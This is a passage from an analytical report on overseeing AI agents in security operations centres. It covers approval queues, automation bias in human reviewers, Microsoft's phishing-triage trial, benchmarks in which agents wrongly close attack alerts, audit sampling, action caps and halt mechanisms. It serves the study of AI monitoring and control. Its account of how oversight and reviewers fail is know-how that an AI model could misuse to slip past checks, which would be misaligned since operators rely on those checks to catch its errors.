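The last two are easy to misread. Palo Alto Networks drew on more than 750 incidents, and KBI Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) specifies that the 72 minutes applies to the fastest 25% of intrusions, so most took longer. Mandiant's 22 seconds is so short because the group that breaks in now often installs the second group's malware during the original infection, and the second group doesn't necessarily do any damage in that time. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that this kind of hand-off appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. Detection also remains the longer delay, as in IBM's breach figures. Mandiant's median dwell time, the period an intruder is inside before being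 detected, was 14 days.

Breakout time is counted from when the intruder gets in, but the analyst can't start reviewing an action until the software has detected and investigated the event. If that takes 17 minutes and the intruder breaks out at the 29-minute average, the analyst has 12 minutes to review the action. A ten-minute review finishes just in time if it begins immediately, but not if it begins after a 40-minute wait or passes to a second person after a 15-minute timeout. Containment after breakout can still limit the harm, but the team then has at least two systems to deal with.

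Stolen accounts can leave even less time to respond. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes criminals who phone employees, pose as IT staff and take over the accounts that give access to a firm's online services. One group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. Breakout time doesn't capture these intrusions because the intruders don't need to move to another system. If the clerk's intruder works that fast, a ten-minute review is too slow even with no queue, which is a good reason to let software disable an ordinary user's account before a person reviews the case.

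All of these companies sell security products or services and benefit when customers worry about speed. ReliaQuest, which sells automation, contrasts its four-minute containment with manual containment that its announcement says takes "up to 16 hours" in one paragraph and 16 hours "on average" in another. It also compares automation with a fully manual process. If software did everything else in four minutes and then waited ten minutes for an analyst's approval, containment would take 14 minutes. To judge how much harm waiting for approval does, a firm would need to know the share of attacks in which those ten minutes changed the outcome, which can't be calculated from average attacker speeds.

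### How common approval is

Approval before action seems to be the usual arrangement. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 70% of respondents said that AI in their SOC can act with human approval, 14% that it can act independently, including some remediation, and 13% that it only makes recommendations. Darktrace, a security vendor, and the research firm AimPoint Group surveyed 1,540 people in 14 countries in October and November 2025. Most held leadership roles, and only 8% were operators, analysts or incident responders.

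Chief information security officers were more likely than threat analysts to report that AI acts independently (18% versus 9%) and less likely to say it only recommends (5% versus 27%). Darktrace suggests that executives overestimate how much autonomy they have deployed, which is plausible since analysts work with the tools every day. If so, the true share with independent action may be below 14%.

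Respondents also had to choose one level of autonomy for the whole SOC, so a firm that lets AI block addresses by itself but requires approval to isolate a server could reasonably choose either answer. The 14% includes both firms where someone watches the software act and firms where no one does.

Two 2026 surveys from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, asked about related topics but had no matching question. In Crowley (2026), *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, 79% of 444 respondents used AI or machine learning, 36% as part of a defined SOC workflow and 43% informally. An analyst who pastes an alert into a chatbot and acts on the answer is a human in the loop, but there is no formal approval step and probably no record of what the chatbot recommended.

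*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on 536 respondents. Of those using AI for security, 7% called their deployment fully autonomous, meaning that it runs with very little oversight. That is half of Darktrace's figure, but it covers every use of AI in security and uses a stricter definition. Bromiley, who works for the vendor Prophet Security, also reports that 49% of respondents would trust AI to classify threats without a person, 37% to respond to incidents, and 30% to confirm that a threat is real. It is odd that more respondents would trust AI to respond to an incident than to confirm the threat, because an automated response to an unconfirmed threat can lock a harmless clerk out of her account.

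Survey wording can change the results considerably. SecurityInfoWatch's *Arctic Wolf Report Highlights Growing Trust Gap as AI Adoption Accelerates* (2026) covers another vendor's survey, in which 53% of 1,350 decision-makers trusted AI with narrowly defined actions, such as blocking malicious addresses. People who trust AI to block an address may not be willing to let it disable accounts. Darktrace's 70% has a different weakness, because it would include a firm even if its analysts approved every request within two seconds.

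### Why reviewers stop checking

If the software's recommendations are right 98% of the time, an analyst who approves everything is also right 98% of the time. An analyst who spends ten minutes checking each request works for more than eight hours, on average, before encountering a mistake. A manager who counts requests handled per shift will prefer the analyst who approves everything.

Psychologists have studied this for decades in other kinds of automation. Complacency means watching a system less closely because it usually works, and automation bias means accepting its output without enough checking. Ghanem summarises research by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who found both effects in experts as well as novices and found that training and instructions did little to prevent them. People became less vigilant when the automation was reliably right and more vigilant when its reliability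 varied. Telling analysts to be careful is therefore unlikely to be enough, and more accurate software may make them check less.

About two thirds of Bromiley's respondents said an AI security tool had pointed their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. Errors that frequent might keep people alert. But the figures cover only the errors that teams noticed, so they leave out any that teams approved and never discovered.

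Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in 1983. As automation becomes more reliable, people take over less often, so they get less practice for the cases left to them, which are harder. An analyst who has approved summaries for two years may struggle to investigate the clerk's login from raw logs when the software fails.

Even a careful reviewer can repeat the software's mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software is wrong in 2% of its requests and an analyst working from scratch would miss one error in ten. If their mistakes were unrelated, wrong actions would get through in 0.2% of cases. But an analyst who first reads "92%, disable the account" and then looks at evidence the software selected will tend to make the same mistakes. If they miss six in ten of the software's errors, that rises to 1.2%.

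Ghanem proposes measuring this ratio by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own mistakes by their miss rate on mistakes that someone else planted. A ratio of 1 means the reviewer provides an independent check. Ghanem hasn't estimated the ratio for analysts, and the closest evidence he cites comes from programming. Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. But writing code with an assistant's help is not quite the same as approving its finished work.

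### Getting reviewers to check

Ghanem lists seven conditions for effective human review and a way to test each. The paper reports no new experiment, so these are design proposals drawn from earlier research.

| Condition | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer can do the task without the software and practises doing so | Share of planted faults found unaided |
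| Time | The decision can wait for longer than a competent review takes | Median review time against the time available; length of the queue |
| Information | The reviewer sees the evidence, its provenance, the software's uncertainty and the limits on what it may do | Missing fields in decision records |
| Judgement first | The reviewer records a view before seeing the recommendation | Share of decisions with such a record; rate of disagreement |
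| Vigilance | The reviewer meets varying reliability and planted faults | Planted faults caught over time; rejection rate against the software's error rate |
| Independence | The reviewer is outside the team that builds or runs the models | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest |
| Power to halt | Someone can stop the system before serious harm occurs | Time taken to stop it in drills |

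The rejection rate is the easiest of these tests to run. If an audit finds that 5% of the software's recommendations are wrong, a thousand requests contain about 50 bad ones, and an analyst who rejected two of the thousand caught at most two. A 5% rejection rate would be less conclusive, because the 50 requests the analyst rejected might not be the bad ones.

Ghanem cites Buçinca and colleagues to support having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the machine's verdict. That study found that people relied less on a machine's wrong answers when they had to form their own view first. Ghanem also hypothesizes, with only indirect support, that reviewers share more of the machine's errors when they see its verdict first.

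Hiding the software's verdict is also difficult in practice, because a request to disable the clerk's account already reveals it. The software would have to mix in alerts it would otherwise close and withhold its score until the analyst had answered. If such alerts made up half the queue, the workload would double. A firm could instead do this for one case in ten, which would still show how often its analysts and software disagree, and would let a person review a few of the alerts the software would have closed.

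Planted test cases are simpler. Someone outside the shift builds a harmless login that looks suspicious, attaches a confident recommendation to disable the account, and makes sure that approving it changes nothing. If 100 real requests contain two errors and the firm adds five planted ones, a reviewer who checks each request finds an error in one out of 15 instead of one in 50. At ten minutes each, the five extra cases take 50 minutes.

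Small samples give imprecise catch rates. If an analyst catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 58% to 92%. Catching 80 of 100 narrows the interval to between 71% and 87%, but collecting 100 results at one planted case per working day takes about five months. A firm will probably learn more by measuring the whole team than by ranking individuals. Ghanem infers the value of planted cases from the finding that varying reliability restores vigilance, and gives no results from a SOC that has tried them.

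Similar reasoning supports unaided practice. If skills fade without use, analysts should regularly investigate cases without the software's help, and doing so for one shift in twenty would take 5% of their time. One of Bromiley's respondents gave a similar reason for treating AI as a "digital intern" whose work the team checks, so that the team still has the skills when the AI fails. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), Bromiley says that a course can teach how tools fail, but that people learn how much to doubt a particular output through practice, preferably where mistakes do little harm. That is an instructor's opinion, and Ghanem reports no trial of unaided practice in security.

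Each of these remedies takes analysts' time, which is scarcest where the queue is longest. Bromiley advises checking in proportion to how much harm a mistake would do, so a team might spend ten minutes on a production server and one on a laptop. Ghanem goes further and argues that at high volume, people who approve every action will catch fewer errors than people who let the software act within set limits and audit a sample afterwards. Ghanem states this as fact when discussing trade-offs, but later lists it as a hypothesis that would fail if reviewers kept catching the same share of errors as volume rose. A SOC that already plants test cases could test this fairly easily.

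## Reviewing only the exceptions

In exception review, people look only at the cases that the software flags or classifies with low confidence, instead of approving every action. If the software attributes the payroll clerk's second login to a VPN, it closes the alert and no analyst reads it.

SOCs already left some alerts unreviewed before they had AI. Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded analysts write blanket rules to suppress noisy alerts and skim the rest by severity. AI agents extend the practice to alerts that would otherwise need an investigation. Intezer, a vendor, reported that its product sent 3.81% of alerts back to customers' staff in 2024. Microsoft says that in most organisations more than 90% of the emails employees report as suspicious are harmless, and that its triage agent closes these so analysts don't have to sort through them. These figures measure how much reading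 people avoid, but not how many attacks were among the closed cases.

### Why wrong closures go unnoticed

An analyst who reads a wrongly flagged alert can correct the mistake, but nobody complains about a wrongly closed one, which is recorded as a resolved case with a plausible explanation. Microsoft's answers to common questions about its security agents describe a change to an alert's status as something that "can easily be reversed". That is technically true, but someone first has to find out which alert to reopen.

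Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied how long an older kind of automatic dismissal lasts. When a detection rule keeps firing on a harmless program, an analyst can write an exclusion into the rule to ignore that program. Over nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules, people added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years, and they lasted about as long when the rule was the only one in the collection covering a type of attack. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions that name a file or folder just by choosing the right filename. Firms adapt these rules for their own use, so some may remove exclusions more often than the public project does.

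Dhananjeyan and U attribute the imbalance to the fact that someone has a reason to add an exclusion when noise appears, but no one has the job of removing it later. Feedback to AI agents could accumulate in the same way. Microsoft's documentation for its triage agent says analysts can correct a verdict on an email and save the correction as a lesson for similar emails. Analysts who read only flagged emails will find only false alarms to correct, so nearly every lesson they save will make the agent more likely to dismiss emails. Elastic describes an agent that looks up how analysts closed earlier alerts from the same rule. If analysts closed 48 of the last 50 as false alarms, that is useful evidence, but it is less reliable if some of the 48 were attacks that nobody recognised.

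### Microsoft's phishing trial

The most direct evidence on exception review comes from a randomised trial of Microsoft's agent. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft and had each judge 25 emails. Bono works at Microsoft, which sells the agent and released it for general use a month after the paper's date.

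The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Expert graders had found 11 attacks among them and 82 harmless messages. The trial randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

- The 52 analysts in the control group saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The 56 in the "aware" group saw the agent's verdict on each email and a short explanation, with the emails it had judged malicious at the front of the queue.
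- The 59 in the "blind" group got the same order, but no verdicts, and didn't know that software had sorted the queue.

The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so Bono had to add some. To create a missed attack, Bono took a real phishing email and attached a "not malicious" verdict with an explanation from a similar harmless email. Each queue contained four attacks that the agent had correctly flagged, one attack with a false "not malicious" verdict, 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts, and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. The agent's precision and recall in each queue were therefore 80%, close to what Microsoft had measured internally on large samples. The aware group also learned that "malicious" verdicts were right 80% of the time and "not malicious" verdicts 95% of the time.

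In the product, analysts read only the emails that the agent judges malicious. In the study, the aware group read all 25 emails, and Bono calculated the results of exception review by combining the group's answers on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest. Bono then compared the number of attacks found per minute of analysts' time with the control group's.

| Share of emails that are attacks | Agent's precision and recall | Attacks found per minute, as a multiple of the control group |
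|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 100% | 6.5 |
| 11.8% | 80% | 5.0 |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 |

The paper's headline figure is 6.5, and the last row is its pessimistic case. The second row is probably the best guide, because it uses the share of attacks in the sample and an accuracy close to Microsoft's measurements. The agent's perfect score on 11 attacks is weak evidence that it catches every attack, since the 95% confidence interval for its recall goes down to about 72%.

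Bono attributes between 78% and 87% of the gain to skipping the emails that the agent closed, and the rest to the agent's verdicts and explanations. Skipping emails should have a large effect. If 11.8% of emails are attacks and a perfect agent removes everything else, the remaining queue has 8.5 times as many attacks per email, even if the analysts get no better at their job.

In the launch announcement, *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, Pinkston (2025) omitted "per minute" and shortened the result to "Identified 6.5X more malicious alerts". The control group found 79% of the attacks, so no method could have found more than 1.27 times as many.

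The share of attacks found changed much less than the speed. It rose from 79% to 88% with a perfect agent but fell to 70% with an 80% agent, because analysts never saw a fifth of the attacks and missed some of the others. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono put the fall at 4 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant, and concluded that productivity improved without any loss of protection. But a trial with about 50 people in each group could easily miss a real difference of that size. The estimate is also outside the range of 3 points either way that the paper gives, in one of its research questions, as an example of an acceptable change.

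### Should anyone read the closed emails?

Because the aware group read the whole queue, the trial also shows what happens when people check emails that the agent would have closed.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's error | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Missing the attack | 12% | 18% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Calling a harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | Calling a harmless email malicious | 14% | 35% |
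| "Not malicious", wrong | Missing the attack | 46% | 17% |

Bono concludes from the first two rows that analysts don't rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts, since the aware group's answers there were not significantly different from the control group's. But in the last row, where the agent wrongly cleared an attack, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who saw no verdict. Each analyst saw only one such email, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the 29-point difference runs from 12 to 46 points. The interval is wide, but even 12 points is a substantial effect, and the result fits earlier research on automation bias.

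The paper uses this result to argue for exception review, on the grounds that showing analysts emails marked "not malicious" has little benefit if they mostly agree with that verdict. But the control group caught 83% of the same attacks, so the result supports showing analysts the emails without the verdict at least as strongly.

The trial's numbers show roughly how much analyst time each choice would take. If employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them attacks, and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%, it flags 120 emails, of which 96 are attacks, and closes 880, of which 24 are attacks. The paper's table lists the time per harmless email as 1.8 for the aware group and 2.4 for the control group. The rows are labelled in seconds, but the figures make sense only as minutes. At 1.9 for each of five attacks and 2.4 for each of 20 harmless emails, a control analyst would need 57.5 for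 the whole queue, close to the 56.9 the table reports.

| What analysts read | Attacks found | Harmless emails called malicious | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 120 flagged emails, with verdicts | 84 | 13 | 5 hours |
| The 880 closed emails, with verdicts | 13 | 120 | 26 hours |
| The 880 closed emails, without verdicts | 20 | 300 | 35 hours |

The first row is clearly the best use of an analyst's time. Whether a firm should stop there depends on the cost of a missed attack. At the $30 per ten minutes assumed earlier, reading the closed emails without verdicts costs about $320 for each extra attack found. Reading them with verdicts costs about $370 and finds fewer attacks. The readers without verdicts would also flag about 300 harmless emails, which someone would have to recheck.

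A missed email of this kind may do less damage than most missed attacks, because an employee was already suspicious enough to report it. Some colleagues may have received the same message and trusted it, though. A firm that gets 1,000 reports a week would need roughly one full-time analyst to read everything the agent closed. For many firms that would be a poor use of an analyst, and Bono's recommendation may well be right for them. But that depends on whether reading the closed emails costs more than it saves, which the paper doesn't calculate.

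The 46% and 17% are hard to apply to real work for two reasons. First, the analysts earned four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email, so "malicious" was the better answer only when the chance of an attack was above 20%. Their pay also depended on speed. An analyst who had been told that 5% of "not malicious" verdicts were wrong therefore had a good reason to accept them quickly, and might have read more carefully if the penalty for a miss had been larger. Second, the planted misses were attacks the agent had actually caught. Emails that really fool the agent may be harder for people too, so unaided analysts might miss more than 17% of them.

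According to Microsoft's documentation, a preview version of the agent now also triages some cloud alerts and three kinds of identity alert, one of which warns that someone has compromised an account by trying common passwords on many users. The phishing trial didn't cover any of these. Wrongly closing an alert about a compromised account is also likely to do more harm than wrongly closing one about an email that someone had already reported. The agent's performance page shows its daily activity, average triage time and computing use, but the documentation includes no estimate of missed attacks.

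### How agents come to close real attacks

Bono had to plant the agent's mistakes, so the trial can't show why agents make them. Tests of AI as an assistant can't show this either. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) found that analysts using Dropzone AI's product completed simulated investigations 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurately, but a person still worked on every case.

ALERT-BENCH, a test that Tsegai and colleagues built, gives better information on the causes. It replays four days of recorded logs from a staged attack through a working SIEM. An agent receives one alert and decides what to search for, when to stop, and whether to close or escalate the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts in the set, 225 are connected with the attack.

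The researchers ran five common designs, all on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest makes up to three searches and then answers. Another searches step by step, using each result to guide the next search. A third runs three such investigations and takes a majority vote. The last two investigate and then review their own conclusions. The designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The simplest did best, although it used the least computing. The majority vote sent the fewest alerts to people, 8.5%, but closed more than half of the attack alerts.

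Failed searches were a large part of the problem. The step-by-step agent closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when it found at least one record. An empty result means only that nothing matched that search. The agent may have searched the wrong hour or used a term that appears only once in the logs, yet the agents tended to close the alert as if they had found evidence that it was harmless.

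Across the benchmark's five designs, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records at all, and 211 of these (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole set, so an alert closed after an empty search was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random. Because most alerts are harmless, 937 of the closures were still correct, and the habit could easily look like good judgement to someone reading a few of them.

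However, empty searches account for only about a third of the missed attacks. Agents also tended to gather less evidence before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though nobody checks the alerts they close. Self-review introduced more errors than it fixed. Of the two designs that reviewed their own conclusions, one corrected 16 decisions and made 79 correct ones wrong, and the other corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Neither reviewed its conclusions in a fresh context, and the first made most of its reversals without new evidence.

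### A redesign that misses far fewer

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to build AIDA, the system of competing agents that correctly closed the mail login case described earlier. The agent that challenges the first agent's verdict receives only the recorded evidence, not that agent's reasoning. The agent that makes the final decision can request more searches first. The software logs an empty search as a gap in the evidence. To close an alert, the agents need either a positive reason to think it harmless or a sufficiently complete investigation.

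On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven of the 225 attacks, or 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of alerts to people, more than any of the five earlier designs, but a perfect system would have escalated 18.0%, because that was the share of alerts that were attacks. AIDA wrongly escalated only 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts.

The attacks in this set were very uniform, so the result is less impressive than it looks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 126 came from software guessing the names of folders on a web server and 94 from a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. Two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the attack alerts and no harmless ones. With hindsight, an instruction to escalate everything from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, better than AIDA on both counts. No firm could rely on such an instruction,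 since harmless web errors are common in practice. Still, a high score on this set mostly shows that a system can recognise one stage of an attack, when the intruder is looking for a way in.

In two of the other five attack alerts, the intruder gained higher privileges on a machine. AIDA missed one of those two and all three of the others. Five cases are too few to support a conclusion, but privilege escalation comes much later in an attack than scanning, and a SOC would particularly want to catch it.

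AIDA still performed reasonably well on a second scenario with more varied attacks, including data theft and password cracking. It caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts in a set of 337 alerts. The miss was again a search failure. An intruder was guessing many web addresses, and the agent searched for the exact address in the alert, which the intruder had tried only once. The search found just the original alert, and the other two agents accepted that as enough. Searching for the computer that sent the requests would probably have found the intruder's other requests.

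The debate between agents may not be what reduced the missed attacks. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first agent working alone caught 92.6% of them, the same share as the full system. The other agents mainly reduced false alarms. The first agent's instructions were that a missed attack is worse than a false alarm, that a search that finds nothing doesn't make an alert harmless, and that for scans the alert's own text may be the only evidence. The last instruction suits the benchmark's attacks very well, and the team had refined its prompts on 170 other alerts from the same scenario. A firm with an existing agent could try similar instructions before paying for a more elaborate design.

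The full design costs about 11 cents per alert with GPT-4.1. Dhananjeyan and U cite one SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, a volume that would cost $2,600 to $14,600 daily. Replacing GPT-4.1 can save money, but results vary widely between models. One small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, matched GPT-4.1's accuracy on the smaller test, while another of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B, caught only 9% of the attacks.

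### SIR-Bench

Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) built a second benchmark, *SIR-Bench*, covering attacks on cloud accounts. They replayed variations of 129 patterns from Amazon Web Services' incident records in test accounts, producing 475 attacks and 319 false alarms. They all work for Amazon Web Services and tested only their own agent.

It missed 14 attacks, or 2.9%, nearly the same share as AIDA. But it also escalated 85 of the 319 false alarms, or 27%, where AIDA escalated about 1%. Many of AIDA's false alarms were routine successful logins, while Begimher and colleagues designed theirs to resemble attacks, for example by having an administrator do something an intruder might also do. Even so, at that rate an agent would send people 27,000 of every 100,000 harmless alerts, so it couldn't spare a large SOC much reading unless most of its alerts were easier than these.

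The agent did worst on alerts about malicious programs running on a server, where it escalated more than half of the false alarms. It could read only the log of actions taken through the cloud provider's controls, which doesn't record what a program does inside a machine. As with the empty searches in ALERT-BENCH, the agent lacked the relevant evidence, but here it usually erred by escalating, which is the better error for a firm that worries most about missed attacks.

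The paper compares the agent with human analysts, who it reports typically catch 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. Those ranges come from operational data on other cases, so they don't establish that the agent would beat analysts on the benchmark. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. The breakdown by attack type implies about 100 escalated false alarms, not the reported 85. The paper also reports that the agent made at least five new findings in 68.4% of attack cases overall, but the highest rate for any single attack type is 61.2%.

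### Auditing what the software closed

A firm that reviews only flagged cases can measure the software's precision but not its recall. Suppose two agents each flag 120 emails, 96 of which are attacks. The first agent also closed 24 attacks without flagging them, and the second closed 240, so their recall is 80% and 29%. An analyst who reads only the flagged emails would not see this difference.

To tell them apart, someone has to read an audit sample, a random selection of the cases the software closed. In the phishing example, suppose an analyst audits 88 of the 880 closed emails and finds two attacks. Since the sample was one in ten, the best estimate is 20 missed attacks in total, and the estimated recall is 96 / (96 + 20), or 83%. The sample has to be random because analysts who pick the cases themselves will tend to choose ones that already look odd, and the error rate among those is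 a poor guide to the error rate among the rest.

Auditors should judge each email before seeing the software's verdict. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict caught only 54% of the attacks. At that rate, auditors who checked all 880 closed emails would find 13 of the 24 missed attacks, and the firm would estimate its agent's recall at 88% when it was actually 80%. Unaided auditors would find about 20, for an estimate of 83%. But unaided analysts also called a third of the harmless emails malicious, so a second person should confirm each supposed miss before the firm counts it.

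Rare attacks are harder to catch by audit. Suppose the software closes 100,000 alerts in a month and three of them are attacks. A random 10% audit would mean 10,000 reviews, or nearly 1,700 hours at ten minutes each, and would have only a 27% chance of including any of the three. A firm can improve the odds by auditing some kinds of alert more heavily. InfoGuard's *AI Analyses in the SOC* describes a security provider's system that groups both closed and escalated cases by sensor type and criticality, with a separate review quota for each group. Software picks the cases at random every week, and reviewers work through a mandatory checklist.

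Auditing some alerts at a higher rate than others makes it harder to estimate how many attacks were missed. Suppose a firm audits 20% of its 500 closed alerts on critical machines and finds two attacks, then audits 1% of its 9,500 other closed alerts and finds one. Scaling up by the audit rates gives about ten missed attacks in the first group and 100 in the second, so nearly all of the firm's estimate of 110 depends on a single alert. Heavy auditing of critical machines is a good way to find the most damaging mistakes, but it leaves the firm with only a rough idea of how many others there are.

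Vendors also audit their own products, but some of their figures are too coarse for this purpose. Intezer reports a margin of error below 2% for its quality measurements. Its product would close 96,190 of every 100,000 alerts, and if that margin applied to the share of wrong closures, up to 1,900 of those could be missed attacks. Dropzone AI borrows its sampling standards from factory inspection, where inspectors check a few items from each batch and reject the batch if too many are defective. That works well for common defects, but a batch of closed alerts can easily pass and still contain a single serious attack. CrowdStrike has its own analysts score its agents' decisions during real intrusions, which helps it learn from attacks that somebody has already discovered.

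Software could also do the auditing. PwC says SOCs usually review about 10% of their closed tickets, and it offers an AI agent that reviews all of them. Reviewing every ticket would remove the sampling problem, but only if the second agent detects attacks that the first one missed. The self-review results from ALERT-BENCH are a reason for caution, although AIDA's separate reviewers did better. A firm could test the reviewing agent on cases that people have already found were wrongly closed.

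An auditor needs more than the software's summary. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) gives an example of a poor justification, a report that dismissed strange network traffic because it was "confirmed to be used for business purposes", without explaining how the traffic fitted the business. For the clerk's login, an auditor should check that she uses that VPN and that the second session came through it. The auditor also needs the list of searches, including those that returned nothing, since "no suspicious activity found" might mean that the software searched the wrong account. Some cases should be audited a few weeks later, because later events, such as a fraudulent payment, may reveal an intrusion that nobody could have recognised on the day. The *AI Decision Review Guidelines* propose tracking how often people reverse automatic closures, but a low reversal rate is reassuring only if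 the reviewers looked this closely.

Planted attacks can fill some of the gaps that random audits leave. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes injecting synthetic attacks into a SOC to measure its performance. If a firm plants 50 attacks and the software closes ten of them, the firm knows that the software missed 20%, without reading thousands of harmless alerts. That figure applies only to the kinds of attack someone thought to plant. Random audits can turn up kinds nobody expected, so a firm that lets software close alerts by itself has good reason to do both.

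## Acting first, with a person able to stop or undo it

When software acts without waiting for approval, people soon notice if it locks someone out by mistake, but not if it wrongly closes an alert. The harm from a mistaken lockout depends on how quickly someone reverses it and how many other people the software locks out in the meantime.

### Limits set in advance

Some responses can't wait for a person. Ghanem's examples include slowing down a burst of automated login attempts and cutting off a machine that is sending out data. For cases like these, an accountable person defines an *action envelope* in advance, which is a set of actions the software may take alone, with limits on each. The software acts at once inside the envelope, and people audit its actions later.

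The limits have to be specific enough for software to enforce. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) gives the example of an agent that may isolate up to five workstations by itself after a high-confidence detection. The cap matters because the basic cost rule treats each alert separately, but one faulty detection rule could isolate 400 harmless laptops within minutes. At the $2,000 per laptop assumed earlier, that would cost $800,000 without a cap, or $10,000 with a cap of five.

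A cap can also slow the response to a real attack. If malware has reached 40 laptops, a cap of five leaves 35 connected until someone approves more isolations, so reaching the cap should page someone, even at night. The cap in Zeltser's sample table applies to each incident, so a fault that opened 80 incidents could still isolate 400 workstations. A firm probably needs a second cap per hour or per day.

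Automatic expiry ends an action after a set time. It suits blocks on internet addresses, because attackers change addresses often and an old one may soon belong to somebody harmless. Microsoft's automatic device isolation also lifts after a defined window, and operators can release the device sooner, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*.

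Expiry is riskier for a laptop. Suppose the software isolates one on Friday evening with 92% confidence that an intruder controls it, and the isolation lapses at midnight before anyone has looked. The chance of an intruder is still 92%, and any malware is still on the laptop. Expiry limits how long a mistaken isolation lasts, but it can also let an intruder back in, so the software should call someone before the time runs out.

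### Undoing and stopping

The last step in undoing an action is usually quick. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that an operator selects the contained device or account and releases it. Before that, someone has to notice the mistake and reach a person with permission to reverse it, which may take much longer at three in the morning. A useful rollback test therefore runs from the clerk's phone call until she can work again. In Zeltser's sample table, every isolation pages the on-call lead, and the help desk can release a machine within minutes.

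An operator must also be able to undo the containment. Microsoft's isolation feature keeps a device connected to the company's security service, so an operator can release the device remotely. If the software disables an account, the person who restores it needs another account that still works.

A veto stops one action, while a halt stops the software from taking any more. If the software isolates a machine every ten seconds and people need five minutes to halt it, it isolates 30 machines before it stops. Ghanem's halt drills therefore measure how long a halt takes.

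Ghanem also wants the halt to work independently of the AI, because an attacker who has fooled or poisoned a model may have defeated every check that depends on it. A simple program that counts isolations and stops the system at a fixed number would be enough, though someone would still have to choose that number and be accountable for it.

### 128 seconds at QNET

Microsoft's 2026 case study of QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC, gives an unusually detailed timeline of software acting first.

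| Time | What happened | Seconds since detection |
|---|---|---|
| 08:30–09:22 | A user opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code | – |
| 09:23:20 | The fetched code ran, and two detection engines raised alerts within the same second | 0 |
| 09:25:02 | The software linked the alerts and chose to isolate the computer | 102 |
| 09:25:16 | The isolation playbook started | 116 |
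| 09:25:28 | The computer was offline except for traffic to Microsoft's security service | 128 |

Linking the alerts and choosing a response took about four fifths of the 128 seconds. An analyst watching live would have had 26 seconds between the decision and the completed isolation, enough to notice the decision but hardly enough to check it. In practice, supervision at QNET meant being able to release the computer afterwards, with an automatic release as a backstop.

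The 128 seconds are also counted from detection. The user had opened the file earlier, so the attacker's code had been on the computer for between three and 55 minutes before the isolation. According to the timeline, the attacker had begun preparing to keep access to the machine before the first alert. Automatically releasing the computer before anyone had cleaned it could therefore have given the attacker another chance.

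The case does show that the product can isolate a real customer's computer about two minutes after detection, without any action by the customer. Microsoft saw no further malicious activity on the machine.

This case can't show how much harm was prevented by acting quickly. Microsoft writes that waiting for a person "could have been the difference" between a contained attack and stolen passwords. With a ten-minute review, the computer would have gone offline at about 09:35, and nobody knows what the attacker would have done by then. The software had detected no sign of the attacker moving to other machines.

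A single case also can't show how often the software is wrong. Microsoft chose the example and had a commercial reason not to choose one in which the software isolated a harmless laptop. Even if Microsoft had picked the case at random, one correct isolation out of one would give a 95% confidence interval for precision of 2.5% to 100%. The same article reports a precision of 99%, which must be based on other data. A buyer would learn more from a list of every isolation over several months, with the outcome of each and the time until release.

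### Ghanem's rule for each action

QNET's computer was a workstation, and the same speed might be a bad idea for a server. Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much autonomy an action should have:

- *Consequence* is how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong.
- *Reversibility* is whether someone can undo the action, and how quickly. Ghanem considers this the most important of the five.
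- *Time-criticality* compares the time available for the decision with the time a competent person needs to review it.
- *Verifiability* is whether something independent of the model can check the decision. Ghanem prefers a deterministic tool to another model.
- *Adversarial exposure* is whether an attacker can influence the information behind the action, or whether the action changes the detection system itself.

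These determine the highest level an action may have on a scale from L0, where a person does the work, to L4.

| Highest level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| L4: the software acts, and people hear of it later or not at all | Reversibility and verifiability are high, and consequence and exposure are low |
| L3: the software acts within an envelope, with a live veto and later audits | There is too little time for review, and reversibility or verifiability is high. Alternatively, the action meets all but one of the L4 conditions |
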